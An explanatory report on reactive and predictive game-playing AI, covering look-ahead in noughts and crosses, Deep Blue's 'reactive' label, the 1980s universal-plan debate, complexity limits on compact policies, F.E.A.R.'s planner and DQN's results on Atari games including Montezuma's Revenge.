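# Reactive and predictive AI in games, and why responding only to the current state is limiting

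## What separates a reactive game player from a predictive one?

A reactive game-playing program goes straight from what it sees to a move, using a fixed rule, a table or a trained neural network. For example, a guard in a video game might shoot whenever the human player comes into view. A predictive program first works out what its possible moves would lead to, sometimes many turns ahead, and then picks the one with the best outcome, as a chess program does when it runs through millions of continuations before each move.

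Writers on AI use "reactive" in at least two senses. Some mean a player that ignores the past, and others mean one that does not compute the future. A program can fit one definition without fitting the other. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, ignored the past but computed future moves. These writers often call reactive designs primitive, saying that they cannot plan and that they fail in any situation their programmers did not foresee. How far that criticism is true depends largely on which sense is meant.

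### States, policies, models and values

The *state* of a game is everything about it at one moment that affects what can happen next. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the state is the marks on the nine squares and whose turn it is. In chess, it also includes some of the game's history, because a king that has moved and come back can no longer castle, and a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. The *observation* is the part of the state that the player can see, which is all of it in chess but excludes the other players' cards in poker.

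A *policy* is a rule that gives a move, or a probability for each move, in every situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, lets the policy depend on every observation and action so far, but notes that the current state is enough when the environment is fixed, known and fully visible. Chess and noughts and crosses meet that condition as far as their rules go. Someone who takes over a chess game halfway through, with a full description of the state, is missing nothing except perhaps some clues about the opponent.

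A *model* computes the next state from a state and a move. For a board game, the programmer can write the rules into the program. Elsewhere, the program may have to learn its model from experience, and researchers then usually call it a *world model*. Zhu calls this term "surprisingly ambiguous", since people also apply it to video generators and to networks that produce predictions and actions together. The narrow sense is enough for games, but it leaves out the opponent. From the rules of noughts and crosses, a program can compute what the board looks like if X takes a corner, but not whether X will take it, so a predictive player also needs some assumption about how the other side plays.

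The last term is *value*, an estimate of how well the game will go from a given state, or after a given move in that state. A convenient scale runs from +1 for a certain win to −1 for a certain loss, with 0 for a draw.

Write o for the observation, s for the state, a for a move and π for the policy. A reactive player computes

a = π(o)

and nothing more. A predictive player has a model f and a value function V. For each legal move a it computes the next state, f(s, a), and then it plays

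a* = argmaxₐ V(f(s, a)),

which is to say the move whose next state has the highest value. If V is only a rough estimate, the program can improve on it by applying f again for each of the opponent's replies, then for its own answers to those, and so on. This is *look-ahead*, or search, and researchers measure its depth in *plies*, a ply being one move by one player.

Reactive and predictive players differ in what they compute when their turn comes. A predictive player that has no memory and makes no random choices always picks the same move in a given state. In principle, someone could run it on every state, record its moves and give the list to a reactive player, which would then play identically. So nobody can tell the two designs apart by watching a game.

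### A position where the designs part

Noughts and crosses is small enough to show this in full. X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. The numbers mark the empty squares:

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

Suppose a programmer has given O a simple rule: complete a line if possible, otherwise block a line that X is about to complete, otherwise take a corner. The rule sounds sensible and needs only the current board. Here O has only one mark, so it has no line to complete. X's two marks lie on a diagonal that O's mark in the centre already blocks. O therefore takes a corner, square 3.

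O now threatens to finish the other diagonal at 7. X has to block there, and the block gives X a third corner. The left column now lacks only square 4, and the bottom row lacks only square 8. O can fill one of them; X fills the other and wins. (Had O started with corner 7, the same thing would have happened in mirror image.)

With the rules of the game as a model, O can look four plies ahead: its own move, X's reply, its next move and X's next reply. A line of play scores +1 if O has won by then, −1 if X has won and 0 if nobody has. There are 312 such lines from this position, including those that end early because X failed to block. To choose a move from these scores, O needs its assumption about X, which is usually that X always picks the move that is worst for O.

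If O takes the corner at 3 and X replies at 7, each of O's four possible moves leaves X a winning reply, so the corner scores −1. If O instead takes the edge at 2, it threatens 8, and X must block there. That block threatens 7, so O blocks at 7, which threatens 3, and X blocks at 3. After these four plies nobody has won, and X had no better move at any point, so the edge scores 0. The other three edges score the same by symmetry. Since 0 is better than −1, O plays an edge. If the game continues, O blocks at 6, X fills the last square, and the game is a draw.

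Search depth matters here. X completes the winning line only on the fourth ply, so a three-ply search would score both the corner and the edge at 0. A predictive player that searched three plies and broke ties in favor of corners would lose just as the rule-follower did.

A reactive player does not have to lose this position either. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's 1972 program for noughts and crosses worked down a list of eight rules, and anyone who follows the list never loses. The fourth rule deals with double threats like this one, which players call forks. Somebody had to look ahead to write that rule, so the calculation was done during programming instead of during play.

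### Memory and learning are different matters

Prediction is separate from memory and learning, and a player can have any of the three without the others. *Memory* is information that the player carries over from earlier moves. *Learning* is a change in its policy, values or model as a result of experience. In most modern systems, the network trains for a long time before the games that count and doesn't change while playing them. A reactive player with no memory is *strictly reactive*.

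A game player can learn without predicting, as a machine from 1961 shows. Donald Michie and Roger Chambers, who had no ready access to a computer, built a noughts-and-crosses player out of 304 matchboxes, one for each board layout on which it might have to move. Coloured beads in each box stood for the empty squares, and the operator drew one at random to choose the move. The operator removed beads for the moves played in a lost game and added beads for those played in a won game. MENACE, as Michie called it, improved with practice. During a game, however, it was strictly reactive, because it chose each move from the current board without a model, look-ahead or any record of its previous move.

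The table places five other players. The Atari network is a neural network that learned to play video games from the screen. Deep Blue is the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A recurrent network reuses some of its internal numbers as input at the next move. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

| Player | Memory of earlier moves | Works out future states | Learned from experience |
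|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted opponent (win, block, corner) | No | No | No |
| Atari network | The last few screen frames | No | Yes |
| Deep Blue | Only for repeated positions | Yes | Little; people set most of its scoring |
| Recurrent network | Yes | Not by design | Yes |
| AlphaZero | The last few positions | Yes | Yes |

Some entries in the memory column depend on what counts as memory. A single frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the Atari network was given several frames at once. This could be called a very short memory or a slightly longer observation, and the choice makes little difference. More importantly, how much a player remembers does not predict whether it looks ahead. Deep Blue has almost no memory and looks far ahead, while a recurrent network may carry a lot of information from move to move and have no procedure for computing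 a future position.

### Why people call Deep Blue a "reactive machine"

A popular classification of AI nevertheless classes Deep Blue as "reactive". *The four types of AI* (Hintze, 2016), an article for general readers by an AI researcher then at Michigan State University, sorts machines into four classes. Reactive machines can neither form memories nor use past experience. Machines with limited memory can look a short way back, as a self-driving car does when it tracks the speed and direction of the cars around it. Machines with a "theory of mind" would represent the thoughts and feelings of others, and self-aware machines would represent themselves. Hintze calls Deep Blue the "perfect example" of a reactive machine, arguing that it ignores everything before the present moment, apart from the chess rule on repetition.

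The scheme is widely used. Coursera, the online-course company, teaches the four types and credits them to Hintze, and TechTarget's *The different types of AI explained* calls the machine that beat Kasparov "reactional AI".

Hintze is right about Deep Blue's lack of memory, and his usage matches textbooks on software agents, which call an agent "purely reactive" when it decides from the present alone. But Deep Blue can manage without a history mostly because of how chess works. The state already contains whatever the rules make relevant about the past, so a chess program loses almost nothing by lacking memory. A self-driving car does need memory, because a single snapshot doesn't show how fast another car is going and the software has to compare several.

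The label "reactive" misleads readers who take it as an account of how Deep Blue chose its moves. Hintze himself writes that Deep Blue "can make predictions about what moves might be next" for both sides. He also says that machines of this type act directly on what they perceive, without relying on an internal concept of the world, and cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued for building only such machines. Brooks's main reason, as Hintze reports it, was that people are not very good at programming accurate simulated worlds. But people can program chess accurately. Its rules fit on a few pages, and Deep Blue's search ran on an exact simulation of them. Neither Deep Blue nor the kind of robot Brooks wanted uses history, but they have very little else in common. Hintze even calls Deep Blue and AlphaGo, Google's Go program, "computerized imaginations", a description that doesn't fit machines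 that only react.

Determinism, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, is independent of everything in the table. Hintze says reactive machines behave in exactly the same way whenever they meet the same situation, and Coursera makes this part of its definition. But MENACE was fully reactive even though it drew its beads at random.

Hintze was asking what separates existing machines from human minds, and the ability to draw on memories of the past may well be the right criterion for that question. It is the wrong criterion for comparing game players, because it groups Deep Blue with the scripted opponent that walked into the fork and leaves out the biggest difference between them.

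### Predicting the result without predicting the board

Working out future states is a cleaner test than memory, but it has a borderline case of its own. Go back to O's choice between the corner and the edge. Suppose that O now has no list of rules and no model, only a table with a number Q(s, a) for each move a in each state s. The number is an estimate of the final result, and all the numbers start at 0. After every game the program shifts the entries for the moves that it played a tenth of the way towards the actual result:

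Q ← Q + 0.1 × (result − Q)

Against an X who never misses a fork, the program loses its first game with the corner, scoring −1, and the corner's entry drops to −0.1. A second loss takes it to −0.19. If the program keeps trying the corner now and then, the entry falls to about −0.65 after ten losses. The edge's entry stays at 0 as long as O then blocks correctly and those games end in draws. When the program just picks the move with the higher entry, it plays the edge.

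This player avoids the trap as reliably as the four-ply search does. Its value of −0.65 is also a prediction in the ordinary sense, because it forecasts how the game will end. But the table doesn't represent X's block on square 7 or the double threat that follows, and nobody could work out from it which squares X will hold two moves later. Researchers who study anticipation in animals and robots call this kind of forecast *payoff anticipation* and distinguish it from *state anticipation*. Since the program never works out a future state, it counts as a reactive player, even though its stored values contain a good deal of information about how games end.

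A reactive player that looks up its moves in a table becomes predictive if the table stores one value for each state, V(s), instead of one for each move. It can no longer read its move off the table, so it has to use a model to compute which state each move leads to, then compare the values of those states. It now looks one ply ahead, even though its values come from the same games and its moves may well be the same.

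Zhu mentions a broader view, that even a bare policy implicitly contains a model of the world, because acting well often requires capturing something of how the world responds. This is hard to believe of a lookup table, since every entry can be inspected and none contains a future board. It is harder to rule out for a large neural network, because its weights are not labeled, and the lack of a search routine in the program does not settle what the network computes when choosing a move.

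## If a perfect list of responses exists, why can't a program just use it?

Newell and Simon needed only eight rules to never lose at noughts and crosses, and in principle much larger games have a perfect set of rules too. If a player can see the whole state, and the game responds to its moves by fixed rules or with fixed odds, then some policy that looks only at the current state does as well as any player could, even one that remembers everything and calculates for hours. Reacting only to the current state is therefore not a handicap in itself, but the perfect policy may be far too big to store, and for some games there is probably no way to shrink it.

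### Why one fixed rule is enough

Let V*(s) be the best average result that any player can get from state s. By the definition of a state, V* depends on s alone and not on how the game got there. Write Q*(s, a) for the best average result after move a in that state. The policy

π*(s) = argmaxₐ Q*(s, a)

always picks a move that keeps the best result within reach. A cleverer player still has to choose some move a, and after that it can average at most Q*(s, a), which is no more than π* gets. In a game that must end, a player that follows π* from start to finish therefore averages V*.

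In games and puzzles with no time limit, a policy that takes the first step of a working plan in each state can still fail to reach the goal. Jonsson and Bäckström, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, show this with an example that amounts to a room with a lamp and a fan, where the goal is to turn on the lamp. Whether the fan is on or off, a planning program might produce a plan that flips the fan's switch and then turns on the lamp. Either plan works, though its first step is unnecessary. But a policy that takes only the first step of the plan for the current state will switch the fan on and off forever. Taking the first step of a *shortest* plan avoids this, because every move then brings the goal one step closer. Jonsson and Bäckström use this to prove that every planning problem of the type they study, with a visible state and no chance, has a fixed rule that reaches the goal from any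 state where the goal is reachable.

Chess adds an opponent who can make any legal move. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) defines a position as the full state of the game, including the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, but ignores the repetition rule. Because chess has no dice or hidden cards, in every position either White can force a win, Black can force a win, or each side can force at least a draw. Suppose a position scores +1 if the machine can force a win, −1 if its opponent can, and 0 otherwise. A machine that always moves to a position with the highest score never throws away a win or a draw, whatever the opponent does. It also can't shuffle its pieces forever, because the move count is part of the position and the game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

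This is a guarantee about the worst case. Against a weak opponent, a machine in a drawn position might do better to set a trap, but the scores rate all drawing moves the same. Shannon remarks that a game between two perfect players would end before the first move, when one of them would look at the board and resign or offer a draw.

We can prove that a perfect policy exists without knowing what it is. Shannon shows this with a variant of chess in which players may pass, where White can always get at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the mirror image of the same position, so Black has no winning move either. The proof doesn't show whether White should pass or which move to play.

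### How big would the list be?

Shannon considers two ways to build a perfect chess machine and dismisses both. One is to search the whole game. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves each gives 10¹²⁰ lines of play. At a million lines per second, Shannon says, choosing the opening move would take more than 10⁹⁰ years. (This is a big understatement: the same figures give about 10¹⁰⁶.)

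The other is a "dictionary" that lists every position with its correct move. A program using it would be strictly reactive. Shannon estimates that there are about 10⁴³ positions, using a formula for the ways to arrange all 32 pieces on 64 squares. The dictionary is vastly smaller than the search because many different sequences of moves lead to the same position, but it is still far too large to build. Even if each entry fit in a single silicon atom, the dictionary would weigh nearly 500 trillion tonnes.

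Some games have a perfect rule that takes up almost no space. In Nim, two players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon describes the known rule: write the pile sizes in binary, one above the other, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is lost. Take piles of 3, 4 and 5:

```
3 = 0 1 1
4 = 1 0 0
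5 = 1 0 1
```

The middle column has only one 1. Removing two matches from the pile of 3 leaves piles of 1, 4 and 5, with an even number of 1s in every column, so that is the winning move. Three piles of up to 1,000 matches have about a billion possible positions, and this short rule covers them all. By 1950 someone had built a machine that played Nim perfectly.

Small parts of chess can also be reduced to a short set of rules. Shannon mentions a 1914 device by Torres y Quevedo that used such rules to play a king and rook against a lone king, and it always forced checkmate. So the number of states matters much less than whether the correct moves follow a pattern that a small program can capture.

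### Pengi and the universal plan

AI researchers argued about this in the late 1980s. Until then, most of them had assumed that a machine should plan a sequence of actions leading to its goal and then carry it out. In *Pengi*, Agre and Chapman (1987) presented a program of the same name that played the video game Pengo without making plans. In the game, a penguin moves around a maze of ice cubes while bees chase it. The penguin and the bees can both kick the cubes, and a sliding cube kills whatever it hits.

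*Situated Activity*, a set of course notes by Spector, shows the idea with a simple escape. A planner would work out the direction away from the nearest bee, run that way until it met a wall, and then kick through. A program in Pengi's style has two rules: run away when a bee is chasing you, and kick the wall if you run into one. The penguin makes the same escape, though nothing in the program represents the sequence.

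*The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (Agre, 1988) describes in detail Pengi's best trick, which takes two kicks. When no cube is in line with the bee, the penguin kicks one so that it slides into another cube and stops in line with the bee. Then the penguin walks around behind the cube and kicks it at the bee. A planner would make the second kick because it was the next step in the plan, but Pengi makes it because it detects a cube, a clear path and a bee in the right arrangement, however the cube got there. If the bee flies off before the second kick, Pengi does whatever suits the new situation.

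Pengi isn't strictly reactive in the sense used here, although it is often called a reactive system. Its visual system keeps markers on important objects from one moment to the next, which gives it a little memory. It also predicts a little, since before the opening kick it traces the cube's path across the screen and checks that another cube will stop it. Agre concedes that the line between this kind of checking and simulation is "not as clear-cut as it appears". Much of the remaining foresight came from the programmers, who knew how the game tends to unfold and built the tactics accordingly, as with the fork rule in noughts and crosses.

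*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposes that a computer do that preparatory work. Given a goal and a description of the available actions, a planner would produce a "universal plan" that specifies a suitable reaction for each anticipated situation. The robot would then need no new plan when something interfered, such as the baby in the paper's example who knocks over the robot's blocks.

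Matthew Ginsberg, a Stanford researcher, objected in 1989 that such plans would be impossibly large. Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, defines a universal plan as any function from situations to actions and then counts. Suppose a robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, which gives 2ⁿ situations, and a possible actions that it can switch on or off. There are then

(2ᵃ)^(2ⁿ)

different universal plans. Now count the circuits that could store them. A gate with two inputs comes in 16 types. Each gate input, and each of the a outputs, can connect to any of the n sensors or g gates. So there are at most

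16ᵍ × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits with g gates. Unless g grows roughly as fast as 2ⁿ, there are far too few circuits to go around. For a single yes-or-no action and 20 sensors, the two counts become equal at about 31,000 gates. For 40 sensors it takes about 15 billion. Almost every possible policy therefore needs an enormous circuit, and accepting slightly wrong actions doesn't generally help, since even the decision whether to act at all can be this complicated.

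Ginsberg concluded that a machine has "to look, to think, and only then to leap". But he thought an approximate universal plan was entirely reasonable for playing a video game, and he didn't dispute that a designer could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations. His doubts were about problems like chess. A player who attacks the queen can work out a reply to the move the opponent actually makes, but a universal plan has to contain a reply to every possible move. Moving one piece by one square can also completely change the right answer.

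### Penguins and fruitcake

Chapman (1989) replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake* that the counting argument would also show that computer vision is impossible, because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels. The argument applies to arbitrary functions, but real tasks are not arbitrary. Many conceivable inputs never occur, and most differences between the rest don't matter.

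Ginsberg had noticed that a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates, so the same count seems to rule out planning too. He answered that people manage to figure out what to do, and that programs might do it the same way because the world is fairly predictable. But if the world is regular enough to make planning possible, those regularities might also allow a reactive policy to be small.

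Chapman backed up the reply with Blockhead, a program written in a day. Ginsberg had proposed the task of stacking nine labeled blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. Blockhead, whose central circuit had 152 gates, copied a stack in a world of 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, ways.

Blockhead manages this by ignoring nearly everything. It puts a marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy, reads the label and finds another block with the same label. Then it moves a marker to the top of whatever is piled on that block and puts the pile on the table one block at a time, regardless of which blocks are in it. Once the block is free, Blockhead adds it to the new stack, moves its marker up to the next block in the stack it is copying, and repeats.

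The figure of 152 gates makes the program look somewhat simpler than it is. It leaves out the visual system, which had direct access to the simulated blocks and didn't have to recognize them in an image. The markers also store information between steps, so Blockhead isn't a pure function from what it sees to what it does. It is still a fair counterexample to Ginsberg's claim about fruitcake, because operations such as finding a block or moving a marker upward are useful for many tasks, and Chapman didn't build them to encode the solution to this one.

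It is much weaker evidence about chess, because stacking blocks has an easy method that works every time, and nobody knows of one for chess tactics. Chapman didn't claim to have one. He wrote that Pengi's design is good at moving around in the world but not at solving problems, and that many tasks do require plans. He also listed Pengi's weaknesses: it works in only one game, doesn't improve with practice and can't recognize some kinds of new situation.

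The two sides had moved closer together by the end of the debate. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as stored answers that use more space to save time. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that cover every situation from plans that cover only some and mainly store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg thought Chapman would accept this distinction. But nobody had yet proved that there is a natural problem no compact policy can solve.

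### Small or fast, but probably not both

Jonsson and Bäckström gave a proof of this kind in 1996, although it rests on an unproved assumption. They call a policy small if its size grows *polynomially* with the problem's size n, meaning no faster than some fixed power such as n³. They call it fast if its running time also grows polynomially. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

A perfect player is easy to make if it only has to be fast or only has to be small. A complete table of states and moves is fast because a program can find the right entry by checking each fact in the state once, but the table is exponentially large. A planner that computes a shortest solution every turn and plays only the first move is small, but it may take exponentially long. A player that uses the table is reactive and one that uses the planner is predictive, even if they make the same moves.

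To show that no policy can be both in general, Jonsson and Bäckström turn a logic problem called 3SAT into a puzzle. A 3SAT problem has n variables and a list of clauses such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. In the puzzle, the player has one switch for each variable and can set it once, to true or to false. There is also a box for every possible clause, at most 8n³ of them, and the player may tick a box as soon as one of its clause's three conditions holds. To test a particular list of clauses, someone ticks the boxes for all clauses not on the list in advance, and the player wins by ticking the rest.

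Every 3SAT problem with n variables is now a starting state of the same puzzle, and no attempt can take more than 8n³ + 2n moves. Suppose a small, fast policy could win from every winnable state. A computer could then quickly solve any 3SAT problem of that size by setting up the boxes and following the policy until it won or got stuck.

Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1982 that small, fast methods of this sort for 3SAT would make the *polynomial hierarchy* collapse. The hierarchy sorts problems into levels, each of which seems harder than the one below, and a collapse would mean that no level above the second is harder than the second. Most complexity theorists believe the hierarchy does not collapse, but as of December 2026, nobody has proved it either way.

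The argument holds whether a programmer writes the policy or a neural network learns it from unlimited practice. Ginsberg was therefore right that some policies can't be compressed, but the count of circuits didn't show this for any particular problem, and Chapman was right that it is no guide to real tasks. Even the fruitcake problem has a hard version. Jonsson and Bäckström cite a 1994 result by Bart Selman that, under a closely related assumption, no small and fast policy can always stack blocks in the *fewest* moves for every goal. Blockhead avoids this difficulty because it only has to finish the stack, in any number of moves.

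Sokoban is a more familiar example. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a Sokoban board has a solution is *PSPACE-complete*. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem, including 3SAT, that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If a network of polynomial size could determine in a single pass whether any given board has a solution, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse.

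This argument doesn't quite cover a network that only chooses the next push. Some boards need exponentially many pushes, so nobody could find out in a reasonable time whether the board had a solution by following the network's moves to the end. This problem doesn't arise in Jonsson and Bäckström's puzzle, because its solutions are always short.

These results also don't rule out strong reactive players. They concern the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, so a network might still solve nearly all the Sokoban boards that people play. They don't apply to ordinary chess, because its board has a fixed size, and no one has proved that a modest-sized network couldn't play chess perfectly.

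Looking ahead doesn't make the hard cases easy, either. If a fast program can always find a shortest solution, then running it and playing the first move is already a small, fast policy. If no such program exists, a predictive player can't always find a shortest solution quickly. Its advantage over a policy with a fixed amount of computation per move is that it can spend more time on a difficult position.

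### Do board games need planning?

Researchers also tried to identify which tasks reactive systems could not handle in practice. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) answered Rodney Brooks, who held that people do nearly everything without an internal model or even concepts. Kirsh agreed that this works for "situation-determined" activities, in which looking closely at the surroundings is enough to settle what to do. A jigsaw puzzle can be one of these if its pieces have distinctive enough shapes, because someone who looks carefully never has to try a piece in the wrong place. Kirsh put "cerebral" activities such as chess and bridge at the other extreme.

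According to *The Interaction of Memory and Explicit Concepts in Learning* (Epstein, 1992), Kirsh expected reactive systems to fail at tasks that involve other independent agents, or that require planning, problem solving or seeing the situation from a perspective other than one's own. Two-player board games seem to meet most of these criteria, so Epstein used them as a test.

Her own program, Hoyle, had 15 simple "Advisors", each of which commented for or against possible moves. Hoyle combined the comments with simple arithmetic and played the winner. After each game it stored some useful facts, including positions that were certain wins or losses with expert play. Epstein compared it with four other programs at noughts and crosses:

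| Program | What it learned | Practice games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henri | Values for patterns along a line | 200 | Still lost 15% |
| N-N/Tree | A neural network, used with a three-ply search | 1,000 | Still lost 8% |
| Dooze | 150 rules linking board patterns to moves | 63 | Apparently perfect |
| A program like Morph, a chess learner | About 50 patterns | About 250 | Perfect |
| Hoyle | 3 positions and 4 expert moves | 11 | Perfect |

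The comparison is rough, since the programs didn't all face the same opponent, and N-N/Tree's opponent sometimes made mistakes. But it shows that a three-ply search can't replace good knowledge of the game, and that the amount a program has to store depends heavily on how it represents the board.

Epstein also tested versions of Hoyle with parts removed. A version that could only recall and imitate earlier games improved very slowly. A version with Hoyle's general principles but no memory played sensibly until a human opponent, playing X, found a winning trick. The opponent kept repeating the trick, and the program lost every time.

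The full program learned to match or beat the expert it faced in each of 14 games, including Qubic, a three-dimensional form of noughts and crosses with more than a billion states. So an opponent doesn't by itself make a game unsuitable for quick reactions, although Kirsh's list suggests that it does. However, Epstein uses "reactive" more loosely than this report does. Hoyle could search up to two plies during play, and it worked out its certain wins and losses between games. Epstein also says that none of its games was as difficult as checkers or chess, so Hoyle didn't play the game Kirsh had used as an example.

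## How far have players that do not look ahead got?

Neural networks with no search routine have outscored a professional games tester at dozens of Atari games, beaten the world champions at Dota 2 and, in 2026, finished the main story of Cyberpunk 2077. Most opponents in commercial video games don't look ahead either. But players that don't look ahead have also failed completely at some games, and the explanations people gave at the time were sometimes wrong.

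### Scripted opponents, and why F.E.A.R. has a planner

Programmers often script a character as a *finite state machine*, a short list of modes, such as patrolling, attacking and fleeing, with rules for switching between them. (Programmers call these modes "states", but the state of the game includes much more.) In Pac-Man (1980), a ghost chases Pac-Man, retreats to its corner or, after Pac-Man eats a power pellet, runs away. In chase mode, the red ghost heads for Pac-Man's current square, while the pink ghost heads for a point four squares in front of him. The pink ghost's rule often cuts Pac-Man off, which looks like anticipation, but the offset is fixed and the ghost never works out where Pac-Man could go.

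State machines run fast, and designers can predict what they will do, which matters because an opponent in a commercial game has to be fun to beat. But they get harder to maintain as they grow. A machine with ten modes can have up to 90 switches between them, and a new behavior may affect many of these.

Monolith Productions ran into this problem with No One Lives Forever 2, before it made F.E.A.R., a 2005 shooting game famous for its clever enemy soldiers. Jeff Orkin, who worked on both games, explained the change of design in a 2006 conference paper, *Three States and a Plan*. In the earlier game, each character goal contained its own small state machine. Late in development, the team decided that characters should turn on the light when they entered a dark room, and the programmers had to revise the state machine in every goal.

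For F.E.A.R., they wrote a list of separate actions instead. Each action has a numerical weight, preconditions that must be true before the character can do it, and effects that it makes true. A planner then searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total weight that achieves the character's current goal. In this system, the light would have needed one new action with the effect "lights on" and one new precondition for walking into a room.

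The planner also helps when an action fails. A soldier who wants to reach the player may plan to open a door. If the player is holding the door shut, the soldier makes a new plan to kick it down. If that fails too, the next plan may be to go through a window. A state machine can produce the same behavior, but only if a programmer has written a rule for the blocked door.

F.E.A.R. is weaker evidence for prediction than its reputation suggests. Its planner works out the effects of a soldier's own actions, but not how the human player will respond. Orkin says the game has no complex squad tactics. When soldiers seem to surround the player, it is usually because each has moved to nearby cover. The planner mainly saved the programmers work and made the soldiers better at getting around obstacles.

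### How DQN turns distant rewards into reactions

Learned reactions had their first big success at DeepMind, an AI company in London. In 2013, Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues presented a network called DQN (deep Q-network) and tested it on seven Atari games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* described a stronger version in *Nature* in 2015. DQN estimates the same kind of Q(s, a) values as the table that learned to avoid the corner in noughts and crosses. It uses a network because a table would need a separate entry for every possible screen, and most screens in an Atari game never appear twice.

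The program looks at every fourth frame of the game. For each decision, it takes the last four frames it looked at, which span about a fifth of a second, shrinks each to 84 × 84 gray pixels and feeds them into the network. The network outputs one number for each joystick action (there are 4 to 18 actions, depending on the game), and the program takes the action with the highest number. During training it sometimes takes a random action instead, to keep trying new things.

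After each action, the program stores what the screen showed, what it did, how the score changed and what the screen showed next. It regularly draws 32 of these records at random from the last million and adjusts the network so that each estimate Q(s, a) moves toward

r + γ × maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the reward, which is +1 for any gain in score, −1 for any loss and 0 otherwise, and s′ is the next state. The last term is the highest value that the network gives to any action in s′. An older copy of the network supplies this value, since otherwise the target would shift with every adjustment. The *discount factor* γ, which is 0.99 in DQN, makes later rewards count for less. Because s′ comes from a screen that the program has seen, DQN doesn't need a model to compute it. Researchers call this *model-free* learning.

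A corridor with three squares shows what the update does. The character starts on square 1, and moving right from square 3 earns one point and ends the game. No other move earns anything. Suppose that all values start at 0, that γ is 0.9, and that the program replaces the old value completely at each update, whereas DQN changes it only a little. If the character walks straight to the exit in each game, the values for moving right are:

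| After game | From square 1 | From square 2 | From square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

In the first game, only the last move leads to a reward, so it gets a value of 1. In the second, the move from square 2 leads to a square where the best value is already 1, so it gets 0.9 × 1. In the third, the move right from square 1 gets 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. Moving left from square 1 bumps into the wall and wastes a turn, so its value never exceeds 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.73. The program therefore goes right without computing anything about squares 2 and 3, because the value of the first move already includes the reward three moves away.

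Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) presents Pan, an agent trained mostly on internet video. According to the paper, the great advantage of a value function is that it turns a hard decision over many steps into a much easier decision over one. Pan gets a picture of a goal, such as a finished wall, and its value function estimates roughly how likely the player is to reach the state it shows later.

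DQN gives little weight to distant rewards, though. It makes about 15 decisions a second, so with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward's weight halves for about every five seconds of delay. A reward one minute away counts for about 0.01% of its full value.

The 2015 version used the same network design and settings for 49 games and played each for about 38 days of game time. It beat the best earlier learning programs at 43 of them. At 29 games, its lead over a player that moves at random was at least 75% of a professional games tester's lead. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN averaged 401 points and the tester 32. It learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it, which a person would probably do by following a plan.

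In Montezuma's Revenge, the human tester scored more than 4,000 points and DQN scored zero. Mnih and colleagues cited it as a game that demands "temporally extended planning strategies", and it became the standard example of what reactive players can't do.

### Did Montezuma's Revenge need planning or exploration?

In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, an explorer has to climb down a ladder, jump to a rope and then to a platform, climb down again, jump over a rolling skull, and climb another ladder to grab a key, which earns the first points in the game. The explorer loses a life by falling too far or touching the skull. A program that starts with random joystick movements almost never gets the key, so r is 0 in almost every record it stores, and the update has almost no reward to spread back.

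The same thing can happen in the corridor. If each square offers two moves and one of them is fatal, a random player gets through three squares once in eight attempts on average, but through 30 squares only once in about a billion. The long corridor still has a perfect reactive policy, perhaps just always going right. DQN's failure to learn a good policy therefore doesn't show that a good policy requires planning.

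In 2016, Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind tested how much exploration mattered by giving a DQN-style player a small extra reward for reaching screens unlike those it had seen before. The player had no model of the game and did not look ahead. It found 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, compared with two for a player without the extra reward, and went on to average about 3,400 points.

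Later programs beat the human score in Montezuma's Revenge. Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues at Uber presented in 2019, keeps an archive of places it has reached. It returns to one by loading a saved copy of the game, explores from there with random moves and adds anything new to the archive. Once this produces a high-scoring sequence of moves, a network learns to play from the screen, practicing the end of the sequence first and then starting from earlier and earlier points. The finished network averaged more than 43,000 points without any game-specific knowledge. DeepMind's Agent57, from 2020, also gets a reward for finding new situations. It scored more than 9,000 and was the first program to pass the standard human score in all 57 games of the usual Atari test set.

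Neither network searches when it plays, so DQN's score of zero is mostly due to poor exploration. Look-ahead alone would not have helped much, because a planner that tries random moves over a few seconds of game time has the same trouble finding the key. In tests that Bellemare and colleagues published in 2013, such a planner also scored zero, even though it could run a perfect copy of the game.

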